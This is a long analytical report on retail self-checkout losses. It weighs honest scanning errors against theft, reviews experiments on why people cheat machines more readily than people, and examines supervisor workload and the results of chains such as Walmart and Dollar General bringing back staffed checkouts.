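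Honest mistakes can explain surprisingly many faulty baskets. One grocer had staff re-scan every item in nearly 20,000 randomly chosen Scan and Go baskets, and they found at least one error in 43.4% of them. Even careful, honest customers could have made some of those errors.

Suppose a shopper has the same small chance *p* of making an error on each item, and an error on one item does not affect the next. The chance of getting all *n* items right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1.8%, the results are:

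| Items in the basket | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|
| 10 | 17% |
| 20 | 30% |
| 50 | 60% |
| 100 | 84% |

ECR Retail Loss calculated the same 30% and 60% from the audit data, and almost 90% for 100 items. A shopper who handles more than 98 items in every 100 correctly will therefore still fail a full re-scan of a 50-item basket more often than not. (Some of the errors will be double scans, which cost the shopper money.)

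The real baskets fit this formula only roughly. Small baskets had errors more often than the formula predicts. Staff found errors in 25.6% of baskets with fewer than 15 items, but the formula gives 22% for a basket of 14 items and only 12% for a basket of seven. Large baskets may have had errors less often than it predicts. The observed rate for baskets of 57 items or more was 67.7%, and the formula gives 64% at 57 items and 77% at 80.

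One likely reason large baskets contain faults less often than the formula predicts is that some faults happen once per trip, however much the customer buys, such as an unscanned carrier bag or a single item stolen on each visit. Another is that shoppers differ. If some people make many errors and others almost none, the errors are concentrated in fewer baskets, which lowers the rate for large baskets. A careless minority and a dishonest one would both have that effect, so basket size does not separate theft from mistakes either. But the calculation does show that a high rate of faulty baskets need not mean a high rate of dishonest customers.

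Fixed machines appear to have far fewer missed scans. The 2026 study found one in 1% to 4.8% of transactions, or 0.1% to 0.5% per item in a basket of ten. The rate for Scan and Go is roughly 1.4% per item if 77% of its errors are missed scans. Customers may really be more accurate at a machine with staff nearby. But the Scan and Go figure comes from re-scanning every item, while the cameras and staff who watch fixed machines probably overlook many missed scans.

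### Frequent small losses and rare large ones

How often theft or mistakes happen is a poor guide to how much they cost. The University of Leicester's figures allow a comparison per 1,000 self-checkout transactions.

| Event | Events per 1,000 transactions | Average cost of each | Loss per 1,000 transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed scan | 10 to 48 | €2.50 | €25 to €120 |
| Look-up error | 1.8 to 2 | €1.50 | €2.70 to €3 |
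| Walkaway | Rare, no rate given | €88 | €88 for each one |

Look-up errors account for little of the money lost, although a third of supervisors said they saw customers deliberately misuse the look-up menu at least once an hour. Retailers may be undercounting these errors, because a camera can detect them only if it can tell similar products apart, such as lemons and limes.

A single walkaway costs as much as 35 missed scans, so a store could have 30 missed scans for every walkaway and still lose more money to walkaways. At the highest missed-scan rate, walkaways cost more in total than missed scans once they exceed about 1 in 730 transactions, and at the lowest rate the threshold is 1 in 3,500.

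### How common are walkaways?

The best available figure for walkaway losses is hard to interpret. ECR Retail Loss surveyed 18 retailers in 2025 and reported that the few that measure these losses typically put them at 0.3% to 0.7%. The same sentence of the report describes this range first as a percentage of self-checkout transactions and then as a percentage of self-checkout sales value. Some of the retailers also estimated that walkaways make up 20% to 30% of their self-checkout losses. These statements imply quite different frequencies of walkaways.

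| What the figure means | Walkaways | Loss per 1,000 transactions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% to 0.7% of transactions | 1 in 330 to 1 in 140 | €264 to €616 |
| 0.3% to 0.7% of sales value | 1 in 1,170 to 1 in 500 | €75 to €175 |
| 20% to 30% of self-checkout losses | 1 in 2,900 to 1 in 1,700 | €31 to €53 |

The second row assumes an average basket of €25. The third assumes the highest missed-scan rate and no losses other than missed scans, look-up errors and walkaways. All three rows use the €88 average.

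The first row is almost certainly wrong. With €25 baskets, it would mean that walkaways alone cost 1.1% to 2.5% of self-checkout sales. That is more than Beck's rule of thumb for all losses combined, and the 2026 results suggest that his rule is already too high. On the other two readings, walkaways cost between 0.25 and 1.5 times the highest missed-scan figure. They are a large part of the problem, but probably not the largest part in most stores.

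Supervisors' impressions point to a higher rate. About a third said that at least once an hour, a customer scanned goods and left without paying. A supervisor with eight machines, each serving 20 customers an hour, sees 160 customers an hour, so one walkaway an hour would be 1 in 160 customers. Supervisors may be counting people they stopped in time, and those who see a lot of theft may have been more willing to answer. Several of the 18 retailers also admitted that they had no reliable figures.

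### How many walkaways begin with a failed payment?

The answer depends partly on how a walkaway is defined. Convenience Store's account of the 2026 study describes it as a customer starting a payment that fails, then abandoning the payment and the bill. Beck's 2018 definition also covers customers who finish scanning and never try to pay. The survey of 18 retailers does not separate failed payments from customers who never tried to pay.

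Failed payments are certainly common enough to cause a lot of accidental non-payment. More than half of supervisors said they dealt with contactless payment problems at least hourly. One common cause is a soft decline, in which the bank refuses a tap and asks the customer to insert the card and enter a PIN. A customer who taps, hears a beep and is already reaching for the bags can easily miss the request. Faking a tap is also fairly easy, as ECR Retail Loss pointed out in its report on the supervisors. Of the supervisors it asked, 90% thought an alert for non-payment would be effective, the highest score for any technology in the survey.

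Payment records could help separate theft from mistakes. A terminal can log whether a bank declined a card or the customer never presented one, and some retailers already use video to look for customers who do not present payment. A walkaway with no card is hard to explain as a mistake, though the log would look the same if the reader missed a tap. A declined card could mean either, because a thief can deliberately present a card that will fail. Several retailers in the 2026 study expect customers to find new ways of making payments fail as other forms of theft get harder.

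The size of the average walkaway doesn't show how much of the loss is theft, either. At €88, it is well above what most people spend at these machines, which mainly handle smaller baskets, as RetailDetail noted. People who filled a trolley intending not to pay would raise the average, but so would the card rules, because an €88 tap is more likely to need a PIN than a smaller one.

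## Why do people cheat a machine more readily than a person?

When a shop replaces a cashier with a machine, several things change at once, so the shop's records can't show which change makes people steal. Experiments can change one thing at a time and almost rule out honest mistakes. In most of them, people cheat a machine more than a person even when nobody could catch them either way, probably because they care what another person thinks of them. In shops, the lower risk of getting caught and the many available excuses probably add to the effect.

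### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is that cheating a machine seems less risky. Criminologists who take the rational choice view assume that people weigh the gain from a theft against the effort and the chance of punishment. With no cashier handling the goods, leaving out an item takes little effort and looks safe. If this explanation is right, machines that catch thieves as often as cashiers do should deter theft equally well. Cautious people should change their behaviour most when the cashier is removed. Theft should also become a habit, because each success lowers the thief's estimate of the risk of being caught.

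According to routine activity theory, from the criminologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson, a theft needs someone willing to steal, something worth stealing and no capable guardian nearby. The criminologist Emmeline Taylor (2018), in *COPS and Robbers*, describes guardians as people able and willing to step in, and argues that self-checkout areas have fewer of them because they have fewer staff. A supervisor checking one customer's age is near the other machines but isn't guarding them. On this account, theft should rise whenever the supervisor is busy, and a camera should deter people only if they believe somebody who can punish them is watching.

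People may behave honestly because they want others to think them honest, even strangers who can't punish them and whom they will never meet again. Economists call this concern social image. Unlike a cashier, a scanner can't form an opinion of a customer. If social image keeps people honest, they should cheat a machine more than a person even when cheating either one carries no risk, and the gap should be widest for lies that are hard to believe.

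Excuses let people break a rule and still think well of themselves. In 1957 the sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza described "techniques of neutralization", the reasons people give themselves for breaking a rule they still believe in. At self-checkout, customers can tell themselves that the barcode wouldn't scan, or that the shop owes them something for doing the cashier's job. If excuses matter, much of the theft should come in small amounts from people who would never hide goods in a coat, and people should steal more when the machine is irritating.

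### Otherwise honest shoppers

*Supermarket Self-Checkouts and Retail Theft* (Taylor, 2016) made the best-known case that self-checkout gives people excuses to steal. Taylor argued that it had created a new kind of shoplifter, the "SWIPERS" ("seemingly well-intentioned patrons engaging in routine shoplifting"). Some take an item by accident and keep doing it when nothing happens. Others swap labels or choose a cheaper product on the screen, and think of this as cheating rather than stealing because they still pay something. Others feel that the shop owes them for the work, the wait or the jobs it has cut. The rest mean to pay but lose patience with the machine.

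Her best evidence is about swaps at an Australian supermarket chain, which found in 2012 that it had sold more carrots than it had stocked. In one week, more than 1,000 self-checkout transactions each included over three one-kilogram bags of carrots. The chain concluded that customers were passing off lighter, more expensive goods, such as grapes and cherries, as carrots. Few people do that by mistake, but the sales records don't show whether the same customers would have stolen in some other way.

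Taylor's evidence for the excuses is weaker. In a survey of 2,634 adults by a voucher website, 19% admitted stealing at self-checkout. Of those, 57% said they did it because they had given up on an item that wouldn't scan, 51% because they were less likely to get caught, and 47% because the machine was easy to fool. Taylor attributes the 57% to accidents and scanning trouble that later became a habit. But bagging an item after giving up on scanning it is a choice, and only 6% said they hadn't noticed at the time. She also warns that the company ran the survey for publicity and never published its methods, and that people may invent excuses afterwards.

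The thieves in that survey gave low risk and frustration as reasons almost equally often, so many people probably have both. One shoplifter, whose reasons were mostly about risk, told The Grocer that he began when he realised how easy self-checkout made it, and that he didn't look like the type of person shops were looking for. In the same article, Matt Hopkins said that most middle-class shoplifters use techniques of neutralisation, or ways of justifying the theft to themselves. The University of Leicester's *Study suggests Mobile Scan and Pay Technology could promote supermarket theft* summarises earlier work by Hopkins and Adrian Beck on customers who scan with their own phones. They found that removing human contact lowers customers' sense of risk and gives thieves "ready-made excuses".

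Taylor supports her claim that the thieves are new with a British government survey in which 86% of supermarkets with self-service tills had experienced shoplifting, compared with 52% of those without. She acknowledges that store size could explain the gap. Bigger supermarkets are more likely to have the machines and, with more customers, more likely to have at least one thief.

### Reporting a coin flip

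In *Honesty in the Digital Age*, Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018) asked 468 students in Zurich to flip a coin ten times at home and report the results. A table showed which side won each time, and every win paid 2 Swiss francs (about $2). Nobody else saw the flips, so a student could claim the full 20 francs with no risk of being caught. Some students read their results to a researcher on a Skype call without video, and others typed them to a researcher in a chat. The rest filled in a web form or called an automated system that played recordings of the researchers' voices.

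The economists couldn't identify individual liars, but they could estimate how much each group lied. Honest students would report wins on about half of their flips. If students also report a share *m* of their losing flips as wins, the share of wins they report, *p*, is 0.5 + 0.5*m*. That gives *m* = 2*p* − 1, so a group that reports 60% wins has reported 20% of its losses as wins.

| How students reported | Students | Flips reported as wins | Losing flips reported as wins |
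|---|---|---|---|
| Call with a researcher | 152 | 53.8% | 7.6% |
| Chat with a researcher | 86 | 55.9% | 11.8% |
| Call with an automated voice | 69 | 60.1% | 20.2% |
| Web form | 161 | 61.7% | 23.4% |

Students cheated about three times as much on the web form as on the call, and the gap was almost the same when the economists repeated both conditions a year later. Students who heard a recorded human voice did not cheat significantly more or less than those who used the form. Whether students spoke or typed to a researcher also made little difference.

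Students reported 9% of losing flips as wins in the two human conditions combined, and 22% in the two machine conditions combined. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Cohn* (2022), a summary of an article by one of the three economists, incorrectly describes these figures as the percentages of people who cheated. A rate of 22% could mean that 22% of the students reported every loss as a win, or that all of them lied about roughly one loss in five.

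By luck alone, 5.5% of students would get eight or more wins, but 8.4% claimed that many when reporting to a person and 20.9% did when reporting to a machine. Claims of six or seven wins were also more common than luck would produce, but equally so whether students reported to a person or a machine. So more students told suspicious-looking lies when no person was listening, as the social image explanation predicts.

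Fear of being caught can't easily explain the gap, because nobody could catch a student in any of the conditions. If some students worried anyway, the cautious ones should have cheated less, especially when reporting to a person. But the economists asked students how willing they were to take risks and found no significant link with cheating in either case. Guardianship doesn't fit well either, since a researcher on the phone could do nothing about a false report.

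To test social image more directly, the economists asked 156 other people to imagine reporting to a researcher and to the automated voice. These people expected to care much less about the impression they made on the researcher when the automated voice took the call. That supports the explanation, though they only imagined the experiment. Two earlier studies had found no significant difference in cheating between telephone and computer, and in one of them hardly anyone cheated. Neither study separated the effect of a person being present from the effect of speaking rather than typing, but they are a reason not to treat a threefold gap as typical.

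### Who chooses the machine?

Shops usually let customers choose between a cashier and a machine, so it matters which customers choose the machine. Maréchal and colleagues had 380 new students report the results of ten coin flips on a web form. The students then flipped ten more times and chose whether to report those results by form or by call, and about half chose each. The chance of choosing the form rose by 5.9 percentage points for every win above five that a student had claimed in the first round, so a student who had claimed nine wins was about 24 points more likely to choose it than one who had claimed five.

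If shoppers behave in the same way, some of the extra theft at self-checkout comes from people who chose it because they meant to steal. Adding cashiers would then reduce losses by less than the difference in loss rates between staffed and self-checkout tills suggests. The economists suggest that firms could screen for fraud by looking more closely at customers who avoid human contact. That might work for insurance claims, but not in a supermarket where over half the transactions go through self-checkout.

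The experiment also shows that a human listener doesn't always keep people honest. In the second round, which included 88 of the students, those who had chosen to call a researcher reported winning 59.7% of the time. This implies they lied about 19% of their losses, nearly as much as students had lied to the automated voice. The group was small, and honest students may have been less likely to turn up because they expected to earn less. But the students may also have grown more comfortable with cheating after doing it once, as Taylor describes among shoppers.

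### Guilt and the feeling of being watched

A customer who doesn't care what the cashier thinks may still feel guilty. Giroux, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested this with imagined shopping trips in *Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt*. In one study, 303 people imagined leaving a store and finding they had been charged only $1.69 for an item priced at $16.90. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average likelihood of reporting the error was 5.60 when a cashier had served them, 5.03 when the checkout used AI and 4.48 at an ordinary self-checkout machine. The guilt they expected to feel for staying silent followed the same order, but the difference in guilt between the two machines was not statistically significant.

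People thought the store was about equally likely to discover the error in all three cases, so the risk of being caught doesn't explain the differences. The evidence for guilt is weaker than the title suggests. Participants first said what they would do and then rated their guilt, so those who had just said they would report the error had a reason to say that silence would feel bad. The checkout had also made the mistake, and keeping quiet about that is easier to live with than deliberately leaving an item unscanned. None of the participants had to give up any money.

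In a third study, 147 people rated how humanlike or machinelike they considered AI, then imagined the same error at an AI checkout. Those who saw AI as more human were slightly more willing to report the error. The authors conclude that shops should make their machines more humanlike. But this perception explained under 5% of the variation in people's answers, and the recorded voice in the coin-flip experiment had no measurable effect on honesty when real money was at stake.

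Pictures of eyes are the best-known attempt to make people feel watched when no one is there. In one university cafeteria, more people paid into an honesty box when a picture of eyes hung nearby than when the picture showed flowers. Maréchal and colleagues point out that other researchers have failed to reproduce effects like this. Machines that appear to notice people have worked better. In one experiment, a humanlike robot that watched participants reduced cheating about as much as a human observer did.

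How people understand a camera also affects whether they cheat. In *The Influence of the Presentation of Camera Surveillance on Cheating*, Jansen, Giebels and colleagues (2018) left 86 students alone, one at a time, to solve nine number puzzles for money, with the answers on a nearby desk. A hidden camera recorded who cheated.

| What the student believed | Students | Cheated |
|---|---|---|
| No camera in the room | 21 | 7 |
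| Somebody is checking the video for punishable behaviour | 20 | 0 |
| Researchers will study the video for body language | 22 | 3 |
| A computer is tracking eye movements, and the student can see the picture on a monitor | 23 | 0 |

The body-language camera did not reduce cheating by a statistically significant amount, while the one linked to punishment did, as the guardian theory predicts. But none of the students who saw themselves on a monitor cheated, even though they believed nobody was watching and the researchers would not keep the video. Neither guardians nor social image can explain that. Seeing themselves may have made it harder to ignore their own standards, and shops have tried to use the same effect by showing customers their own image on screens at the till. Only ten of the 86 students cheated, though, so the pattern could have changed if a few students had chosen differently.

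The presence of other people can partly replace monitoring. In *Peer Effects in Unethical Behavior*, Pascual-Ezama, Dunfield and colleagues (2015) paid Spanish students for each page of word puzzles they said they had finished. Some students dropped an unnamed notebook on a pile and reported their own total. When these students worked alone, 48% of the pages they claimed were false, compared with 26% when they worked in a room with classmates. The figure rose back to 47% when several planted students finished suspiciously fast, perhaps because cheating now looked normal. Students who had to hand a named notebook to the researcher didn't cheat at all, alone or in company, so the presence of others made a difference only when checking was loose.

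### When the machine can catch a lie

Self-checkout machines check people with weight sensors and cameras, so an experiment in which no lie can be caught misses something important. Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025), in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, added checks and penalties. They had 170 students at Paderborn University in Germany each draw a card numbered 1 to 6 in private and type the number into a computer. One student in each session won €15 times the number they reported, a prize of €15 to €90. The students did not know that 95 of the 100 cards were 2s. Every card drawn was a 2 except for one 1, which the student reported truthfully, so the researchers could tell who had lied and by how much.

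Two random draws decided whether the winner was penalized. For a report of *r*, the chance that the checker looked at the card was *r*/10, so 60% for a 6. If the checker looked and the card showed a lower number, *a*, the chance of a penalty was (*r* − *a*)/*r*. The overall chance of a penalty was therefore (*r* − *a*)/10, so each point of exaggeration added 10 percentage points. A penalty cut the prize to €7.50 times the true number.

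A student with a 2 could report it honestly and win €30 for certain. Reporting a 5 would bring a 70% chance of €75 and a 30% chance of €15, an average of €57. Reporting a 6 would bring an average of €60, with a 40% chance of a penalty. Lying paid more on average, but anyone who knew the odds and disliked risk had a good reason to report less than a 6.

Some students faced a human checker, who drew numbered balls from an urn, and others faced a computer program that showed animations as it worked. In some sessions the instructions explained the odds, while in the others students knew only that a person or a machine would decide whether to check the card and whether to reduce the prize.

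| Checker and rules | Students | Honest | Exaggerated, but below 6 | Reported a 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, rules explained | 48 | 52% | 35% | 13% |
| Machine, rules explained | 41 | 51% | 39% | 10% |
| Person, rules hidden | 43 | 60% | 19% | 21% |
| Machine, rules hidden | 38 | 42% | 11% | 47% |

When students knew the rules, they lied as often and by as much to the machine as to the person, though with groups this small the study could have missed a real difference of ten points or more. When the rules were hidden, students told fewer modest lies to either checker, presumably because those who didn't know the odds saw no modest lie as safe. The biggest lies became much more common with the machine, where nearly half of students reported a 6, compared with about a fifth of those who faced a person. The share who lied at all also looked higher with the machine, at 58% against 40%,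 but the four groups' rates did not differ significantly.

The researchers mainly compared how much the liars exaggerated, so the comparison included only 17 people from one hidden-rules group and 22 from the other. The difference between person and machine was still statistically significant when they included the honest students. They are more confident about the effect of hiding the machine's rules, which was twice as large.

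Risk explains part of these results. Liars rated themselves as more willing to take risks than honest students did, and this link was missing in the coin-flip experiment, where lying carried no risk. But risk can't explain why the machine with hidden rules drew the biggest lies. The students overwhelmingly thought that people make more mistakes than machines and use more discretion, so they should have expected the machine to be harder to fool. Protte and Mir Djawadi suggest that lying to a person feels wrong, whereas lying to a machine with unknown rules feels more like placing a bet. That fits both the social-image and excuse explanations, but they did not measure what the students felt. A researcher still looked at the winner's card in the machine sessions, which may have held some students back. If so, the true difference is larger.

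Self-checkout resembles the machine with hidden rules, because customers rarely know what the cameras can detect or how often staff re-scan a basket. This doesn't mean shops should publish those details. About half the students lied even when they knew the odds, though most of those who lied exaggerated only modestly. Announcing the odds of being caught might reduce large thefts but increase small ones, and would show thieves which baskets were safest.

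### From coin flips to groceries

The experiments fit together fairly well if the strength of the checks decides which explanation matters. When a check is certain, as with the named notebooks, hardly anyone cheats, whoever is in the room. When checks are absent or hard to predict, people are freer to cheat, and it starts to matter whether someone is present who might think badly of them. Most self-checkouts are like this, with patchy checks and a supervisor who is often busy elsewhere. Excuses probably matter more in shops than in any of these experiments, because shoppers can blame a scanning failure, while a coin flip gives participants no such excuse. Excuses are therefore the least tested of the four explanations, and possibly the one whose importance laboratory experiments most understate.

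People who lie for small sums in experiments may also be more likely to behave dishonestly in real life. Maréchal and colleagues list studies in which people who cheated on coin flips or similar tasks were also more likely to dodge fares on public transport, miss work or water down the milk they sold. Human contact can affect larger sums as well. In one study, bank customers who received a personal call from their bank were less likely to default on a loan than those who got only a letter.

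The cheating experiments still differ greatly from self-checkout. The participants were mostly students, who tend to be less honest than older people and non-students. They dealt with either a person or a machine, whereas a self-checkout customer usually has a supervisor and other shoppers nearby. They also took part only once or twice, while shoppers come back every week.

The size of the effect does not carry over from the coin-flip experiment to stores. Students lied to machines about 22% of their losing flips, and store losses rose by 22% in the first year of self-checkout in the University of Leicester study, but the match is a coincidence. Shoppers in the 2018 videos left 0.44% of the value of their self-checkout goods unscanned, and some of that was accidental. Even if all of it was theft, the students cheated at roughly 50 times that rate. A false coin flip costs a university 2 francs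 and breaks no law, while stealing from a store is a crime.

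## How many machines can one person watch, and does putting staff back help?

Supervisors say one person can watch about six machines, but more than a third of those who work alone have more than that. Some chains have brought cashiers back, and police calls or shrink then fell sharply, although other things changed at the same time. In an ordinary supermarket, a second supervisor's wages usually exceed the value of the goods they could save, which helps explain why one person so often watches so many machines.

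### One person, many machines

Beck's 2022 survey for ECR Retail Loss, the fullest account of the job, drew answers from 6,170 supervisors, 59% of whom usually worked alone. Of those who usually worked alone, 38% covered seven or more machines, and 16% covered nine or more. When Beck asked how many machines they could manage effectively, 84% of supervisors chose six or fewer, and most of those chose four or fewer.

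Only 37% of supervisors felt able to monitor all their machines. Another 38% could cope when the store was quiet, and 25% said they could not monitor them all. Supervisors with fewer machines did better, but over half of those with one to four still struggled at least some of the time. In that group, 47% said they could cope, compared with 26% of those with nine or more. Beck points out that a count of machines leaves out how many customers use them and how often the machines signal for help.

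Training was associated with a difference of about the same size. Of the supervisors who had received some, 42% said they could cope, compared with 24% of those who had received none. The figure was 53% for those with a day or more of training and 35% for those with only an hour or so. Stores have cut back on training. In Beck's 2011 survey, two-thirds of supervisors had received at least a day, but by 2022 only 28% of those with any training had. But a well-run store may both train people properly and give them fewer machines, so the survey can't show how much the training itself helps.

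One retailer supplied 3,072 of the responses, about half, so the percentages depend heavily on conditions in one company. Everseen, which sells camera software for checkouts, paid for part of the research. Although 96% of supervisors say more staff would be effective, Beck himself asks who wouldn't want more help. The survey measures how stretched people feel and doesn't show that stores with more supervisors lose less.

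### Where the attention goes

The most frequent interruptions are age checks, security tags and weight alerts. Each one stops a machine until the supervisor walks over and clears it, usually with their back to everyone else. The law requires the age checks, but stores add the tags and weight alerts to prevent theft, and clearing them takes up time the supervisor would otherwise spend watching for theft.

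A rough calculation shows how quickly the time for watching runs out as machines are added. Suppose each machine serves 20 customers an hour, 40% of customers need help once, and each problem takes 30 seconds, including the walk. Helping then takes an average of 12 seconds per customer. Since *n* machines serve 20*n* customers an hour, the supervisor has 180/*n* seconds per customer, which leaves 180/*n* − 12 seconds for watching.

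| Machines | Share of the hour spent on problems | Watching time left per customer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 27% | 33 seconds |
| 6 | 40% | 18 seconds |
| 8 | 53% | 10.5 seconds |
| 12 | 80% | 3 seconds |

With 15 machines, a supervisor has no time left to watch customers. The inputs are guesses, and a supervisor can take in several customers at a glance, but better inputs would not change the pattern. Going from 4 machines to 12 cuts the watching time per customer by a factor of eleven, because each added machine brings more interruptions and spreads the remaining time over more people. Halving the interruptions would triple the watching time at 12 machines, from 3 seconds to 9, but raise it by less than a fifth at 4 machines, from 33 seconds to 39. So stores that give each supervisor many machines have the most to gain from cutting false alarms, where a check flags a customer who has done nothing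 wrong.

The cashiers whom Moradi and colleagues interviewed described the same difficulty. One in rural Pennsylvania said that a customer could disrupt the whole machine just by moving something in the bagging area. A grocery worker in Nevada had seen thieves work in pairs, with one deliberately setting off an alert to draw the supervisor over while the other left items unscanned. When the store was quiet, the problem was boredom, and one interviewee played games on his phone when the manager was away.

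A supervisor who spots a theft can't always stop it. Stores tended to tell staff not to intervene, and one cashier explained that a customer might be armed. So staff intervened indirectly. Some blamed the machine, telling a customer who was leaving without paying that the card hadn't gone through. Others offered so much help that a thief would give up. A worker at a home-improvement store said his team had recovered several trolleys of expensive goods this way. An extra supervisor can do this, unlike a camera, but it takes time and courage.

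In Beck's survey, 32% of the supervisors who answered the question said that violence or verbal abuse happened at least weekly. Supervisors with more machines reported it more often, but the correlation was weak (0.19, which accounts for under 4% of the variation), and large stores in rough areas may have both more machines and more abuse. Among people on longer shifts, 42% reported frequent abuse, compared with 24% of those on shifts of one to two hours, though longer shifts also leave more time for something to happen. Supervisors said customers became abusive when they lost patience waiting for help or when staff caught them with unpaid goods. Adding staff should shorten the waits, but those staff might also catch more people with unpaid goods.

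### Bringing the cashiers back

A few chains have moved back toward staffed checkout. Walmart began testing stores with no staffed tills in 2020, and by 2024 only one such store was left, in a small town in Quebec, according to CBC News' *More stores are ditching self-checkout amid theft and customer complaints*. The company had also removed every self-checkout machine from six American stores in eight months. Fortune (2023) reported that the British supermarket chain Booths was taking out its machines, and Newsweek reported that Five Below, an American discount chain, planned to have staff scan customers' goods at the machines.

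Other retailers kept the machines but restricted their use. In March 2024, Target limited self-checkout to ten items and opened more staffed lanes, and Dollar General set a limit of five items in many stores, according to KMOV's *A Walmart location is replacing self-checkout lanes with staffed checkout aisles* (2024). An item limit caps how much a store can lose when one customer leaves without paying, and it sends large baskets, where errors are most likely, to a cashier, but it doesn't make customers scan more accurately.

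These reversals involve few machines compared with the number in use. While Walmart was removing machines from three stores in Albuquerque, it was adding more elsewhere than it took away. Its most recent removal, in South Philadelphia in March 2026, affected one of its five stores in the city. That store kept a few machines for the contractors who deliver Walmart's orders, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Walmart’s rollback of self-checkout continues. This time in South Philadelphia* (2026). But in a 2026 survey of 340 retailers, 36% planned to invest in self-checkout, down seven percentage points from a year earlier, according to TechSpot's *Retailers are pulling back from self-checkout after years of theft* (2026).

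Companies have seldom said what happened to their losses after they put staff back. The Walmart store in Shrewsbury, Missouri, and the Dollar General chain are the two cases with before-and-after figures.

### Police calls in Shrewsbury

Walmart began removing the self-checkout machines from its store in Shrewsbury, a suburb of St. Louis, in mid-April 2024, and expected the work to take two weeks. Police responded to 509 calls from the store between January and May of that year and 183 in the same months of 2025, a fall of 64%. Arrests fell from 108 to 49. Men's Journal's *Walmart Makes Sudden Self-Checkout Decision After Alarming Police Data* credits the figures to a local newspaper, the Webster-Kirkwood Times.

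The actual drop may have been larger, because the 2024 figure includes about seven weeks during and after the removal of the machines. If calls fell to the 2025 rate as soon as the removal began, the store went from about 4.3 calls a day to 1.2, a drop of 72%.

Police calls from the rest of Shrewsbury held steady or rose slightly, so a general decline in police work doesn't explain the drop at Walmart. B98.5, a Maine radio station relaying an article in People magazine, reported that the Shrewsbury police had 1,915 calls in the 2024 period, over a quarter of them from Walmart, and that Walmart's share a year later was 11%. If Walmart's 183 calls in 2025 were 11% of the total, the total was about 1,660. Calls from elsewhere in town therefore went from about 1,410 to about 1,480, though rounding in the 11% could put the second number anywhere from 1,410 to 1,560.

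Walmart may still have acted at an unusually bad moment. The Shrewsbury Police Department's weekly *Police Crime Report* (2024) counts shoplifting incidents along Watson Road, the business strip where the store is.

| Week | Shoplifting incidents on Watson Road |
|---|---|
| 13 to 19 March 2023 | 4 |
| 20 to 26 March 2023 | 1 |
| 22 to 28 May 2023 | 11 |
| 1 to 7 April 2024, just before the removal | 27 |
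| 15 to 21 April 2024, during the removal | 15 |

Five weeks are too few to establish a trend, and the figures cover every shop on the road. But if the machines were already in place in 2023, something else drove the rise to 27, and that cause might have faded without any change at the tills. Kiosk Marketplace's *Walmart reverses course on self-checkout following spike in theft, police calls* (2025) also describes the removal as a response to a significant increase in calls. Walmart instead cited feedback from customers and employees, shopping behaviour and business needs, according to Grocery Dive.

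Calls to the police are also a poor measure of theft. The Walmart in nearby Maplewood produced 1,472 calls in a year. The police chief mentioned drug use, drunkenness and car accidents, and attributed the high number to the size of the crowd, 40 South News reported. If the Shrewsbury store lost customers when it removed its machines, calls of every kind would have fallen. Calls also depend on someone noticing a theft and reporting it. Staff who had been catching people at the machines would have caught fewer once the machines were gone, but some of those thieves may have gone back to hiding goods under their coats or moved to another shop.

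The fall was still so large that removing the machines probably contributed to it. Overall crime in neighboring St. Louis fell by 15% in 2024, according to the City of St. Louis' *Police News*, less than a quarter of the fall at the store. But removing the machines also meant putting staff at the front of the shop. A study of shoplifting at a Walmart in Paducah, Kentucky, hosted by the POP Center, which collects research on policing, listed understaffed self-checkouts beside the exit and the removal of door greeters among the causes. The Shrewsbury figures don't show how much of the fall came from each change, and a store that kept its machines and added supervisors might have seen much of the same fall.

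### Dollar General's shrink

Dollar General made a much larger change, removing self-checkout from 12,000 stores in 2024, and its shrink has fallen ever since. In the last quarter of the 2024 financial year, shrink was 68 basis points lower than a year earlier (Fortune, 2025). In the next financial year, the year-over-year drop was 108 basis points in the second quarter (Retail Dive), about 90 in the third (Singh, 2026: *Dollar General's Shrink Reduction Is Now the Key Margin Tailwind*) and about 80 in the fourth (MarketBeat, 2026: *Dollar General Q4 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*).

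Each figure compares a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, so the two fourth-quarter figures can be added. Together they show that Dollar General's fourth-quarter shrink fell by about 148 basis points (1.48 percentage points) over two years. Retailers typically lose 1.4% to 1.6% of sales to shrink in total, by the estimate Fortune cites. Dollar General's reduction alone was about that large, so its starting level must have been exceptionally high.

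Removing the machines can't plausibly account for all of that. Under Beck's rule of thumb, which probably overestimates losses, a store that put every sale through self-checkout would lose an extra 100 basis points. Dollar General's customers also used staffed tills, so removing the machines should have recovered less than 100. The rule is based on large retailers, mostly grocers. A discount shop with few staff might lose more on each sale, but it would have to lose far more to explain the whole change.

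Dollar General has also reported that shrink fell in about 6,500 stores that never had self-checkout. It credits other measures too, including carrying a smaller range of products. Studies of self-checkout usually lack such a comparison group, and the company could use these stores for a difference-in-differences estimate. Suppose shrink in the third quarter had improved by 60 basis points in the 6,500 stores. If those stores are a third of the chain and have average sales, the others must have improved by about 105 for the whole chain to reach 90. Removing self-checkout could then explain at most 45 points in the stores that lost their machines, which is about 30 of the 90 points across the chain, or a third. The company has publicly given the chain average and said that both groups improved, but that is not enough to work out the real split.

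Some of the improvement probably had nothing to do with the chain's own changes. American retailers reported a general fall in shoplifting for 2025, which should have helped even a chain that did nothing. But the decline was uneven. Las Vegas police recorded 4,747 shoplifting cases by late August 2025, up 10.5% on the year before, according to UNLV CBER's *Summerlin area command tops reported shoplifting cases so far in 2025* (2025). Dollar General would need to compare stores in the same towns to remove the effect of these trends.

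The timing is also hard to interpret. Where stores count their stock only once a year, a removal in spring 2024 could keep improving the reported figures well into 2025, which would explain some of the later gains. But in the winter of 2025–26, more than a year and a half after the machines were removed, shrink was still falling by 80 basis points a year, probably mostly because of the other measures.

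### What a second supervisor is worth

If a supermarket sells €400,000 of goods a week, 41% of that through self-checkout, and customers leave 0.44% of the self-checkout goods unscanned, it loses 400,000 × 0.41 × 0.0044, or about €720 a week. At €20 an hour, that would pay for 36 hours of a supervisor's time. If the store opens 15 hours a day, a second supervisor for all 105 opening hours a week would cost €2,100, nearly three times the loss from missed scans.

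The store can afford even 36 hours only if the second supervisor stops every missed scan. If they stop half, it can afford 18 hours. The €720 is also based on retail prices. The store receives the full price when a supervisor reminds a customer to scan a forgotten steak, but it saves only what it paid the supplier when a thief puts the steak back.

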